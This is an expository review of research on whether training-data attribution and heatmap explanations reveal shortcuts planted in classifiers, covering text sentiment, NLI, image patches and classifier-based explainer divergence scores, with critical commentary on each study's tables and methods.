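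Participants also knew more than the engineer with the knee model. The researchers had told them that an artifact was a link between sentiment and the presence or absence of specific words, so they didn't have to consider a review's length, punctuation or topic. Highlighting words helps someone who is looking for words, and the researchers acknowledge in the first version of the paper that the setup in some sense favored training-feature attribution for this reason.

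The choice of queries also helped. All ten were errors from a test set in which the researchers had broken the link between the planted words and the label, so the shortcut probably caused many of them. They are like the tagged adult in the hand X-ray example, and ordinary test data would contain few such cases.

Participants could try new inputs, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A student who suspects "bizarre" can add it to a negative review and see whether the prediction changes. The highlights may have worked mainly by suggesting things to test, which would be useful in practice. But no group could try inputs without also seeing an explanation, so the study doesn't show how many of the words people would have found by trial and error alone. It also didn't give participants the pooled word lists, which would have saved them most of the reading.

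A later experiment supports the idea that whole examples are too coarse. In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) studied named-entity recognition, where a model labels the words in a text that name people, places and organizations. They planted an artifact that made the model label the next word as a person, then looked for the cause of those predictions. When they scored the influence of individual training words, the top word was always next to a planted artifact, but when they scored whole training examples, the top examples contained the artifact only 26.3% of the time. Every query contained the artifact, so the result shows how much finer scoring helps once someone has the right query.

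More recent methods for language models can also score individual words in a training text. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two versions of a model, one adjusted toward a text it has generated and one adjusted away from it. They then measure how much the loss on each training text differs between the two versions. That loss is an average over words, so a program can divide the score among them. They tested the method on facts and writing styles, not on planted shortcuts.

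### Automatic tests on ratings and shared words

People took part only in the study with planted words. For two shortcuts that other researchers had already found, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a program to check the results.

The first was the rating that some IMDB reviewers include in their text, such as "8/10". A rating is a shortcut only if the task is to judge sentiment from the rest of the text, as the researchers assume. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and subtracting it from 10, so that a 9 became a 1, changed 34%. Setting it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%. The model used the ratings, but most of its predictions stayed the same after each change. It relied on the shortcut much less than the networks in the X-ray test did.

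The second shortcut was word overlap. The queries were 1,000 sentence pairs from the HANS dataset, and the researchers examined those the model wrongly labeled as entailed. All the words of a HANS hypothesis also occur in its premise, so marking words in the query can't distinguish the shared ones. Ordinary training pairs have both shared and unshared words, so a method can reveal the pattern by marking the shared ones.

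In the table, the ratings column gives the percentage of queries for which a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. The overlap column gives the percentage for which the top training word appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis.

| Source of the examples | How the words are chosen | Ratings | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Query only | Gradient | 64.0 | – |
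| Query only | Integrated gradients | 78.0 | – |
| Relative influence | All words count equally | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Relative influence | Gradient | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence | Integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence | Classifier | 48.0 | – |
| Neighbor retrieval | Gradient | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Neighbor retrieval | Integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Neighbor retrieval | Classifier | 99.0 | – |

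Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank input and the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero when the model is very confident.

The result of 0.0 for unmarked examples follows almost directly from how the researchers calculated it. If every word in a review counts equally, the most frequent words in the list will be ones like "the" and "and", whatever the ranking. The classifier also uses no word-level gradients, but with neighbor retrieval it found a rating for 99% of the queries. The rankings therefore contained the evidence, and comparing hundreds of reviews at the top with hundreds at the bottom was enough to extract it.

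The best method differs between the two columns. Neighbor retrieval with integrated gradients was the best combination for word overlap, but for ratings it was the third worst of the seven that use training examples. Relative influence with plain gradients did very well on ratings, but on word overlap it was only 6 points better than counting all words equally. Pezeshkpour and colleagues nevertheless chose this combination for their remaining experiments. They could compare the methods on shortcuts they already knew, but someone looking for an unsuspected shortcut doesn't know which column their problem resembles.

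Neighbor retrieval's advantage on word overlap probably comes mainly from which words the gradient marks, not from better training examples. In their earlier comparison, Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured the word overlap between premise and hypothesis in each method's top ten examples. It was 57% for neighbor retrieval and 56% for relative influence, compared with 44% for plain influence functions and 40% for random examples. A clean model would be a useful comparison here too, because shared words are often the nouns a sentence is about, and a gradient might mark those even in a model that ignores overlap.

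The first version of the paper included another planted test, which the conference version omits. The researchers added "dragon" to positive short film reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the training examples. Methods that mark the query put one of these words first 12% to 14% of the time, while the six versions of training-feature attribution did so 30% to 99% of the time. The classifier with neighbor retrieval was again the best. But the paper reports no check that the model relied on the two words, so query highlighting could have scored low partly because some predictions depended on other words.

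### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then applied their methods to datasets where they didn't know what they would find. These cases are closer to the engineer's problem, but they have no known answers to check the results against.

One dataset had 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on such data tend to give higher toxicity scores to tweets in African American English, and the researchers looked for the cause. They first read the full text of influential training tweets for correct and incorrect predictions. The two groups seemed to differ, but the researchers couldn't identify anything abnormal in them, even though they were experts who knew the model was biased.

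After excluding words in a hate-speech lexicon, the researchers made one word list by marking words in the queries and another by pooling the marked training words. The first list contained a period, "you", "@", "the", a colon and "&", and the second contained "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". To check the lists, they masked each item in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking a listed item changed between 5.0% ("trash") and 33.3% ("white") of predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

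The model's sensitivity to punctuation was a new finding that the researchers had not been looking for. But it is weaker evidence for training-feature attribution in particular, because marking words in the queries would have exposed the reliance on punctuation about as well. The average change was about 11% for the six items from the queries and about 14% for the six from the training tweets, and the second figure falls to about 10% without "white". "White trash" is also an insult, so a model that reacts to those two words may be partly right to do so.

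In another case, which appears only in the first version of the paper, the training examples were more informative than the query. The task was to decide whether statements such as "Sam Mendes is married to Rachel Weisz" are true, using a large database of facts. The words marked in the queries were unhelpful, but the pooled training words were mostly place names, and marked examples suggested that the model looked for a place shared by the two people. The researchers then added the same place to both names in false statements, as in "Sam Mendes of Spain". Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 41.9% for statements about marriage and from 100% to 30.4% for statements about children. Randomly chosen places worked almost as well as the ones from the list. However, the researchers didn't try adding an irrelevant word that wasn't a place to both names, so the model may respond to any repeated word.

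BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading the influential examples was enough to suggest a pattern. The model got the question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" wrong, and the most influential training example asked whether Thai basil is the same as sweet basil. Other errors also had influential examples with similarly worded questions. For half of the test questions containing "same", the pooling classifier put that word among its ten highest weights.

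The researchers rephrased these questions to test whether the model depended on the wording. Changing them to "Is X and Y the same?" should not affect any answers, but it changed 10% of the predictions. Changing them to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it changed only 23% of the predictions. So the model doesn't handle such questions properly. As Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge, however, the wording is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because questions of this form don't favor either answer in the dataset.

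The similar wording may also reflect the ranking method more than the cause of the errors. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data, and compared language models' gradients on the resulting 35 datasets. After correction for noise, the cosine similarity was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same type of answer and near 0 for the same benchmark with different types. They varied the form of the answer, not the question, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to BoolQ. But it is now more plausible that a gradient-based ranking would return similarly worded questions even when the wording had nothing to do with the error. Checking which examples were influential for questions the model answered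 correctly would have helped to settle this.

### Finding queries that bring out the artifact

Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set. Their procedure starts with a set of queries, either an ordinary held-out sample or a few deliberately difficult cases. The user then applies the explanations, pools the marked words or inspects the marked examples, and edits the queries to test whatever looks suspicious. These steps all depend on having queries that bring out the artifact.

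In the test with film ratings, the researchers chose 100 reviews that all had a rating. An ordinary user who started with the model's errors would probably see few ratings, because a reviewer who writes "8/10" usually liked the film, so the rating normally helps the model reach the right answer. The HANS queries also suited the test, because the dataset was designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

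A search of the training data doesn't need such queries. For comparison, Pezeshkpour and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with a label in the IMDB training reviews, without using the model or the test set. One of the top five was a number from 1 to 10. That would make an attentive user suspicious, but it doesn't show that the model relies on ratings.

Such searches can miss the ratings too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose patterns in IMDB reviews and kept the ten that best passed a series of statistical filters. All ten were sentiment words, such as "awesome" and "stupid", not ratings.

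Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that annotators could build challenging queries interactively, by trying out inputs on the model. The students in their study did something similar when they typed in text to test their guesses. But the students knew they were looking for words, and an annotator without that hint would first have to decide what kind of feature to vary.

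## Coloured patches planted in photographs

A user who doesn't know what kind of feature to vary can still collect a model's mistakes. A model that has learned to recognize sheep by a mark in the corner of the photograph may fail on sheep without the mark, and those failures are useful queries even if the user has never noticed the mark. Bacha and George tried this in 2025 with a planted red square. They applied training-feature attribution, which marks the influential parts of a retrieved training example, to pixels instead of words.

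### One misclassified sheep

Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep and left the validation and test images unaltered. The network learned to treat the square as the sign of a sheep, and it often classified the test sheep, which had no square, as cows.

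Bacha and George explained one of these errors in two ways. Grad-CAM, a feature attribution that draws a coarse heatmap from the network's internal activity, mainly highlighted the sheep. This doesn't help a user, because the network should base its prediction on the animal. Gradient cosine, which compares the directions of two loss gradients, ranked training images of sheep with red squares highest. They then calculated how sensitive the top image's score was to each of its pixels, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues had done for words, and averaged the resulting map over noisy copies of the image to remove speckle. The map highlighted the red square far more than the animal.

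If every training photo of a sheep had a square, as with the tagged X-rays of children, the ranking alone proves little, because a user who browsed a few of those photos would also have seen the squares. The pixel map is better evidence because it separates the square from the sheep.

Bacha and George say that Grad-CAM had to fail because the square isn't in the test image. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem more generally. They planted a colorful patch on every benign image in a set of skin photographs and on none of the malignant ones. When tested without the patches, the trained network got 99% of malignant images right but only 4% of benign ones, so it was treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer. An ordinary heatmap can't show this because it can only mark what is in the image.

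But on benign images that had the patch, 40% of the attribution fell inside it. Grad-CAM might likewise have marked the red square on a training sheep, without a ranking or a new kind of map. Bacha and George tried Grad-CAM only on the test image, so their comparison doesn't show that training-feature attribution was necessary.

A heatmap can also highlight the place where an artifact is missing, if the artifact was always in the same position in training. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written with an AI model, planted a white marker in the top left corner of every training image of a car and none of a cat. Grad-CAM's peak still fell in that corner on 92% of test images without the marker. A heatmap that highlights an empty corner would puzzle an attentive user and so serve as a useful warning. The test used only one small network, but it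 shows that the failure on the sheep isn't inevitable.

### Whether the patched sheep help or harm

A training example is helpful if its gradient cosine with the query is positive, meaning that one more training step on it would lower the loss on the query, and harmful if the cosine is negative, meaning that the step would raise the loss. When the model has made a mistake and the loss uses the query's true label, Bacha and George recommend looking at the most harmful examples. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, the most harmful examples were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map marked the dog.

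In the red-square test, they call the patched sheep the most influential images and don't give the sign. With only two classes, it can be worked out. Let $m(x)$ be the network's output for "sheep" minus its output for "cow". The loss gradient for any image is then $\nabla_\theta m(x)$ times a number that is negative for a sheep and positive for a cow, so

$$S(z,q) = \pm\cos\big(\nabla_\theta m(x_z),\, \nabla_\theta m(x_q)\big)$$

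with a plus if the two images have the same label and a minus if they don't. A training sheep could harm a test sheep only if a step that made the network more confident about the first made it less confident about the second. That seems unlikely for two photographs of sheep. By this score, the patched sheep were therefore probably helpful and the harmful images were cows, although the squares on the sheep had caused the error. (If the query loss used the predicted label, "cow", all the signs would flip.) A user who followed the advice to inspect the harmful end might see nothing but cows, so it is safer to look at both ends of the ranking.

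The score concerns a single further step, while the damage happened over the whole of training. Once the square had made sheep easy to classify, the network had little reason to learn what sheep look like. Bacha and George analyze a linear model that can make this precise. In ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, each prediction splits exactly into contributions from each feature of each training example. With a single training example $z$ that has the target value 1, the split is

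$$f(q) = \sum_k z_k\,(A q)_k, \qquad A = (z z^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bacha and George use a case in which one feature of one example deserves all the credit, and the formula assigns it correctly. A different, invented case fits the sheep better. Let the first feature be the patch and the second the animal, let the training sheep be (2, 1), and let $\lambda = 1$. For a test sheep without a patch, (0, 1), the training animal contributes +0.83 and the training patch −0.67, for a total of 0.17. Had the training sheep been (0, 1), the total would have been 0.50. The patched image as a whole still pushes the prediction toward "sheep", but its patch cancels most of that push.

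### Patched dogs and patched ships

The sheep test uses only a few pictures. An appendix reports a larger test on images of dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Bacha and George put a coloured patch in the lower right corner of some of the training images of dogs. They varied the share of dog images with the patch over 17 values from 0% to 100%, training a small network from scratch each time. To see whether the network had linked the patch to dogs, they added it to test images of ships.

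As the share of patched dogs in the training set rose, the networks increasingly mistook patched ships for dogs, but they still recognized dogs without a patch until almost all the training dogs had one. When an artifact is on only half of a class, a model may therefore already rely on it while making few errors on clean images. A user whose search starts from those errors would have little to investigate.

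For each network, the researchers took five patched ships as queries and found the ten training images most harmful to each, giving 50 pixel maps per network. Patched dogs are harmful in this test because they share the query's patch but have a different label, so another training step that strengthens the link between patch and dog raises the loss on the ship. For each map, the researchers measured what fraction of the 10% of pixels with the highest values fell inside the patch. This fraction rose with the share of patched dogs.

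The size of the patch limits how high the fraction can go. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so the top 10% is about 102 pixels. An 8 by 8 patch would contain 6% of those pixels if the map were random and at most 63% if it were perfect. The fraction also rises partly because more dogs have patches. When 5% of the dogs have one, ten dogs picked at random would include a patched dog less than half the time. When 95% have one, nearly all ten would be patched. The fraction could therefore rise even if the maps became no better at marking a patch.

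The network trained without patches gives a baseline for how often the maps mark that corner when no patch is there. It can't give a false-alarm rate, because its training images have no patch for a map to mark wrongly. Measuring that rate would have required a network trained on equal numbers of patched dogs, ships and cars that had learned to ignore the patch. Heatmaps in the X-ray test often marked a hospital tag that the model ignored, and pixel maps could likewise mark the patch because it is a bright square with sharp edges, even if the network ignored it.

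All these queries also contained the patch, so the only measurements of how well the maps find it come from the easier case, in which the tester already knows what to add to the query. For clean queries, the more interesting case, the evidence is the sheep example.

### Whether the marked pixels matter

A map can look convincing and still mark pixels that had no effect. To test for this, Bacha and George trained a network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and took 50 test images as queries. For each query, they found the 20 most helpful images in the remaining 10%. They kept only the pixels with the highest values in each image's map, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. If the map is right, this step should lower the loss on the query more than a step on an image that keeps the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

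| Pixels kept | Change in query loss, random pixels | Change in query loss, top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The top pixels did better at every level up to 60%, and at 70% the difference was no longer significant. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 1,000 pairs were independent, but each query appears in 20 of them.

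Random pixels are also a weak baseline. Scattered dots hardly show an object, while any map that marked the main object would leave something recognizable, whether or not it marked what linked the image to the query. The check also used only helpful images without a planted patch, so it supports the claim that the maps mark useful pixels in general but doesn't test their accuracy on harmful images or shortcuts.

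Bacha and George chose gradient cosine because it avoids inverting the Hessian and did best on the tests by Hanawa and colleagues. They also tried influence functions, with less satisfactory results. For one query, the top ten images by gradient cosine looked similar to the query image, while influence functions often returned odd images that seemed to be outliers. This is consistent with influence functions' bias toward examples with large gradients.

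Relative influence corrects for this by dividing an example's influence by the size of the parameter shift it causes. Write $g_q$ and $g_z$ for the loss gradients of the query and the training example, and let $\lambda$ now be the constant added to the diagonal of the Hessian. When $\lambda$ is very large, the Hessian drops out:

$$-\frac{g_q^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g_z}{\lVert (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g_z \rVert} \;\approx\; -\frac{g_q^\top g_z}{\lVert g_z \rVert}$$

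For a fixed query, the right side orders the training images exactly as gradient cosine does, with the sign reversed. Dividing by the length of $g_z$ also keeps an easy example, such as a patched sheep, from ranking low just because its gradient is tiny.

In a test that fits this account, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (April 2026) planted a 3-by-3 grid of black and white pixels in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the label of the next class. For queries with the same grid, influence-based methods did poorly at retrieving the planted images, while the paper's own method found nearly all of them. Influence functions are usually good at finding wrong labels, but the grid made these wrong labels predictable, so the trained network's loss on the images was probably low.

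### Starting from errors on clean data

The sheep test succeeded on a query without the artifact, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found no detectable trace of the shortcut with such queries. The choice of query probably explains much of the difference. Adebayo and colleagues pooled artifact-free images of every class, and the model didn't need its shortcut on most of them. Bacha and George picked an artifact-free image that the model got wrong, from the one class that normally had the artifact. A user can choose such an image by knowing the correct labels, without having to identify the artifact.

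Others had already traced failures back to training data. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, identify the training examples responsible for a given failure and erase their effect from the model. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, average the scores over groups of validation images, so that the result doesn't depend on one query. In their main example, a network classified faces as young or old, and the training set had too few old women and young men. Removing the training images that most harmed the worst-performing groups raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.7% to 75.6%.

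A person looking at the removed images might not have worked out what was wrong. When Jain and colleagues looked at the kinds of faces with the worst scores, they found many labeling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as gray. Someone reading those images might have fixed the labels without noticing the link between age and sex. The method also needs validation images with group labels, so someone must already suspect which groups matter, although in one variant the groups are derived from the scores.

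All of this requires data in which the shortcut fails, which the engineer with the knee model may not have if the test images came from the same hospital as the training images. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) loosens this requirement somewhat by starting from held-out images that the model either gets wrong or classifies with little confidence. A program describes how these images differ from the training images that the model classifies most confidently, then edits images to test each difference. The program selected the right edits when given a library of edits known to suit the benchmarks, but did worse when it had to generate the edits itself.

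With clean data, a user can already tell from the fall in accuracy that something is wrong, and needs the ranking and the pixel map only to find the cause. Bacha and George didn't test whether someone who hasn't heard about the patch could find it this way. Their example is about as easy as possible, since a red square on a photograph of a sheep is hard to overlook even without a map. A blurred background, which rankings could detect only when the query was also blurred, would be a harder test. A correct map would highlight everything around the animal, and a user could easily mistake that for reliance on grass.

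## Whether a trained classifier can read what people miss

A poor result in a user study can mean either that the explanations held no evidence of the shortcut or that people overlooked it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the person with a classifier, trained it on explanations of shortcut models and clean models, and tested whether it could tell which kind of model a new explanation came from. It often could, even on queries where a person would have no reason to expect a trace of the shortcut.

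### Objections to the earlier measures

The measures in the X-ray test depend on how similar two explanations are, and each kind of explanation needs its own similarity formula. Cardozo and colleagues' version used visual similarity for heatmaps, the overlap in class and artifact for lists of training examples, and the negative of a distance for concept scores. A heatmap score of 0.8 and a concept score of −0.1 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of explanation is better at exposing shortcuts. Pure noise also has no fixed score, so a useless explanation can go unnoticed.

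To demonstrate both problems, they invented explanations of known quality for a task with hearts and ovals, where one shape had a stripe. If the hearts had the stripe, the ideal ranking for a shortcut model consists of striped hearts, unless the query is an unstriped oval, which doesn't trigger the shortcut. The ideal ranking for a clean model always consists of examples of the query's own class (without stripes, judging by the scores). Random training images replace some of the examples in the noisy version and all of them in the random version. The researchers also made ideal, noisy and random versions of heatmaps and concept scores.

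The cause-for-concern column shows how similar the two models' explanations are for queries without the stripe. The last column gives the trained classifier's accuracy.

| Explanation | Quality | Cause for concern | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Ideal | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Heatmap | Noisy | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Heatmap | Random | 0.996 | 0.512 |
| Ranking | Ideal | 0.500 | 0.824 |
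| Ranking | Noisy | 0.712 | 0.668 |
| Ranking | Random | 0.915 | 0.515 |
| Concepts | Ideal | 0.000 | 0.750 |
| Concepts | Noisy | −0.412 | 0.617 |
| Concepts | Random | −0.481 | 0.491 |

The earlier measure gives random heatmaps almost the same score as ideal ones. It does separate random rankings from ideal ones, but someone who saw only the score of 0.915 would not know that it came from noise. The classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.5 for all three random explanations.

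The heatmap comparison may exaggerate the problem. Two unrelated noise images would normally have a visual similarity near zero, not 0.996. The similarity index has constants that push it toward 1 when pixel values are small compared with the assumed range, so the settings may partly explain the high score. The ranking formula also differs from the one Adebayo and colleagues used, which was the class match. But the objection about the missing baseline holds either way.

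### How the classifier learns

Cardozo and colleagues planted three artifacts: a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The images came from dSprites, which shows flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which shows colored solids in a simple room. The models had to recognize the shape, and images of one shape had the artifact.

For each artifact, the researchers used 80% of the images to train 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models from different random starting weights. They reserved 30 models of each kind for the final test. To make a training example for the classifier, a program took an image from a second portion of the data (14%), picked one of the other 140 models at random and computed the explanation. The classifier then labeled the explanation "shortcut" or "clean". The final test combined the last 6% of the images with the 60 reserved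 models, so these images and models were new to the classifier. The score is the share of correct labels, and guessing would give 0.5.

The large number of models is an improvement because, with only one model of each kind, a classifier could learn the quirks of those two networks, which would differ even if both were clean.

The method has a basis in information theory. Let $P_s$ and $P_c$ be the distributions of explanations from shortcut models and clean models. If the loss is the classifier's average surprise at the right answer, measured in bits, then the best possible classifier has the loss

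$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{JS}(P_s, P_c)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose explanations differ only in whether their top training examples have a tag, which they do in 80% of explanations from shortcut models and 20% of those from clean ones. The best classifier would answer "shortcut" with 80% confidence when there are tags and "clean" with 80% confidence when there are none. It would be right 80% of the time, and its loss would be 0.72 bits, so the divergence would be $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits.

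A trained classifier is rarely the best possible one, and its extra loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 bits of loss, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess. Cardozo and colleagues found the loss hard to estimate for this reason, so they used accuracy, which also has a clear baseline.

Statisticians had used the same idea for other kinds of data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe training a classifier to tell two samples apart and checking whether its accuracy on new examples exceeds chance. If it does, the samples come from different distributions. A classifier can take the whole explanation as input. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that older methods such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Adebayo and colleagues used, work well only for one-dimensional data.

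An accuracy near 0.5 is harder to interpret. It shows only that this classifier, with this much training data, found no pattern it could use, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a simple classifier can miss complicated patterns. Cardozo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the explanation very probably contains no information about the shortcut.

### Rankings and heatmaps of simple shapes

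The rankings came from TracIn and the heatmaps from integrated gradients. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all queries.

| Artifact | Rankings, dSprites | Heatmaps, dSprites | Rankings, 3dshapes | Heatmaps, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.675 | 1.000 |
| Stripe | 0.881 | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.996 |
| Noise | 0.795 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.987 |

Rankings did better than heatmaps for every artifact on dSprites and worse for every artifact on 3dshapes, so neither is better in general. Concept scores, at 0.569 to 0.744, came last in all but one of the six comparisons. Even on a common scale, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a list of concepts gives the classifier only a few numbers, while a heatmap gives it one for every pixel. Cardozo and colleagues mention this as a limit on the concept scores.

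Even the noise left a trace that the classifier could use. Like the blur in the X-ray test, the noise covers much of the image and has no outline. It was the hardest artifact for heatmaps on both datasets, but with rankings the classifier scored lowest on the square in 3dshapes.

The reported 95% intervals extend no more than 0.04 from each score. They are probably too narrow, because thousands of explanations can come from the same 60 test models. In the worst case, the classifier gets all of a model's explanations right or all of them wrong, so the test has only 60 independent results. By the formula in Lopez-Paz and Oquab, accuracy would then have to exceed about 0.61 to rule out chance at the 5% level, and every score in the table does.

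Those scores are also for single explanations, and an engineer can look at many from the same model. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 explanations would raise an accuracy of 0.675 to about 0.97. Errors for one model are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but even a modest score on single explanations could be useful.

### Scoring higher than the ideal explanation

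Cardozo and colleagues also split the results by query type. In the table below, the affected class is the shape that had the artifact in training. The ideal ranking is the invented ranking from the task with hearts and ovals, and the other columns show TracIn on dSprites.

| Query | Ideal ranking | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected class, no artifact | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 0.884 |
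| Affected class, with artifact | 0.949 | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.890 |
| Other class, with artifact | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.913 | 0.796 |
| Other class, no artifact | 0.496 | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.707 |

The first row covers queries like an untagged X-ray from the class that usually has tags. The X-ray test pooled such queries with all other untagged images. Here the classifier did very well on them, which agrees with the misclassified sheep example.

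The last row is much more surprising. For an oval without the stripe, the ideal ranking is the same for both kinds of model, so no classifier given ideal rankings can beat guessing. Yet with real rankings, the classifier reached 0.860 for the square. On such queries in 3dshapes, it scored 0.615 to 0.844 with rankings and 0.984 to 1.000 with heatmaps. The invented explanation is ideal only for a person who looks for the artifact among the retrieved images, so the classifier must have used something else.

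One candidate is the artifact itself. The researchers trained the shortcut models on a dataset with the artifact and the clean models on a clean dataset. If the clean dataset contained no squares at all, a single square among the retrieved images would give away the shortcut model, whether or not the model relied on squares. Their own figures count against this as the main cue. For artifact-free queries, the lists from the two kinds of model had an overlap of 0.991 in class and artifact, where 1 means identical. If the clean models' lists had no squares, the shortcut models' lists could have squares in only about 1.8% of places. In lists of ten, about one list in six would then contain a square, and a classifier that relied on this would be right less than 60% of the time. (The paper prints the same nine values of the earlier measures for rankings on both datasets, probably through a copying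 error, so this argument may hold for only one of them.)

The shortcut could also change the order of the other training examples. Images with the square are easy examples with small gradients, so TracIn may give them less weight and rank different images at the top, even for queries about other shapes. Since every model trained on images from the same collection, a classifier could learn that certain images tend to rank high in shortcut models. The shortcut would really cause this pattern, but the pattern wouldn't help a person looking at the list or a classifier given a different collection.

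At worst, the classifier may have learned a difference between the two groups of models that has little to do with the shortcut. The groups had different training data, and the researchers adjusted the strength of each artifact to make the shortcut models rely on it as much as possible. Any systematic side effect, such as a difference in confidence, would raise the classifier's accuracy. The perfect score for heatmaps of the square on 3dshapes, the same for all four types of query, looks more like the result of such a side effect than of a faint trace of the square. Cardozo and colleagues report that the method is robust to changes in training procedure and network type, and conclude that a shortcut can change how a model handles even unrelated classes.

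Models trained on images where the square appears equally often on every shape would be a useful control. If a classifier could also tell these models from ordinary clean ones, its accuracy would not measure reliance on the shortcut.

### Information in an explanation and its use by a person

Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in the 3dshapes heatmaps of ordinary queries from other classes, although the classifier was almost always right about them. They didn't test whether other people would see one. Still, the example shows why researchers need to measure the information in an explanation separately from how much it helps a person.

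Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to make this distinction precise. The theoretical value of information is how much it would improve the decisions of a perfectly rational agent who knows how it relates to the truth. Its behavioral value is how much it changes people's actual decisions when they receive it. A trained classifier gives a rough lower estimate of the theoretical value, because a better classifier might extract more.

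An explanation can contain much more information than its reader uses. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one with toxic comments in its data and one without. They asked a judge, another language model standing in for a person, to tell the two apart using explanations that listed the internal features that mattered most for an input. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could use, but they raised the actual judge's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five features raised it by 4, although the last two added almost no information.

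People can also become more accurate when the explanation gives them no information. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Seeing the two nearest training examples raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points, and seeing heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Perhaps any explanation made people more willing to follow the model's predictions, which were more accurate than their own judgments.

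Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested whether trained programs and people could detect a planted fault in the data from the same explanations. The explanations were feature attributions for models that predicted income. In the faulty datasets, the researchers had replaced the age of 10% of high earners with 38, the average. The table shows how often programs and people correctly identified whether the fault was present, based on explanations of 1,000 predictions.

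| Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

People did much worse than the program even though they had practiced on 15 examples with feedback. But the explanations that worked best for the program also worked best for people. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using such programs to choose which explanations to test on people, but warn against treating a program's accuracy as a measure of usefulness. The program also needed many explanations. With SHAP, its accuracy rose from 63.2% with one explanation to 99.8% with a hundred. The experiment had only 20 participants per explanation, and nobody has made the same comparison for training-point rankings and planted shortcuts.

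By this standard, the work of Cardozo and colleagues counters part of the negative result by showing that explanations of artifact-free queries can contain information about the model that the comparison of class matches failed to detect. It does not contradict the finding that people accepted shortcut models after seeing influence rankings, because a person can't be expected to compare the order of images with the rankings a hundred other models would have returned.

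### Artifacts that the classifier has not met

The shortcut was unknown only to an imagined user, although the paper's title refers to "unknown" spurious correlations. The classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the square before it classified others that relied on the same square. To do the same for the knee X-rays, the engineer would have to train dozens of models to rely on the hospital tag. An engineer who already knew about the tag could instead paste it onto a few X-rays and see whether the predictions changed.

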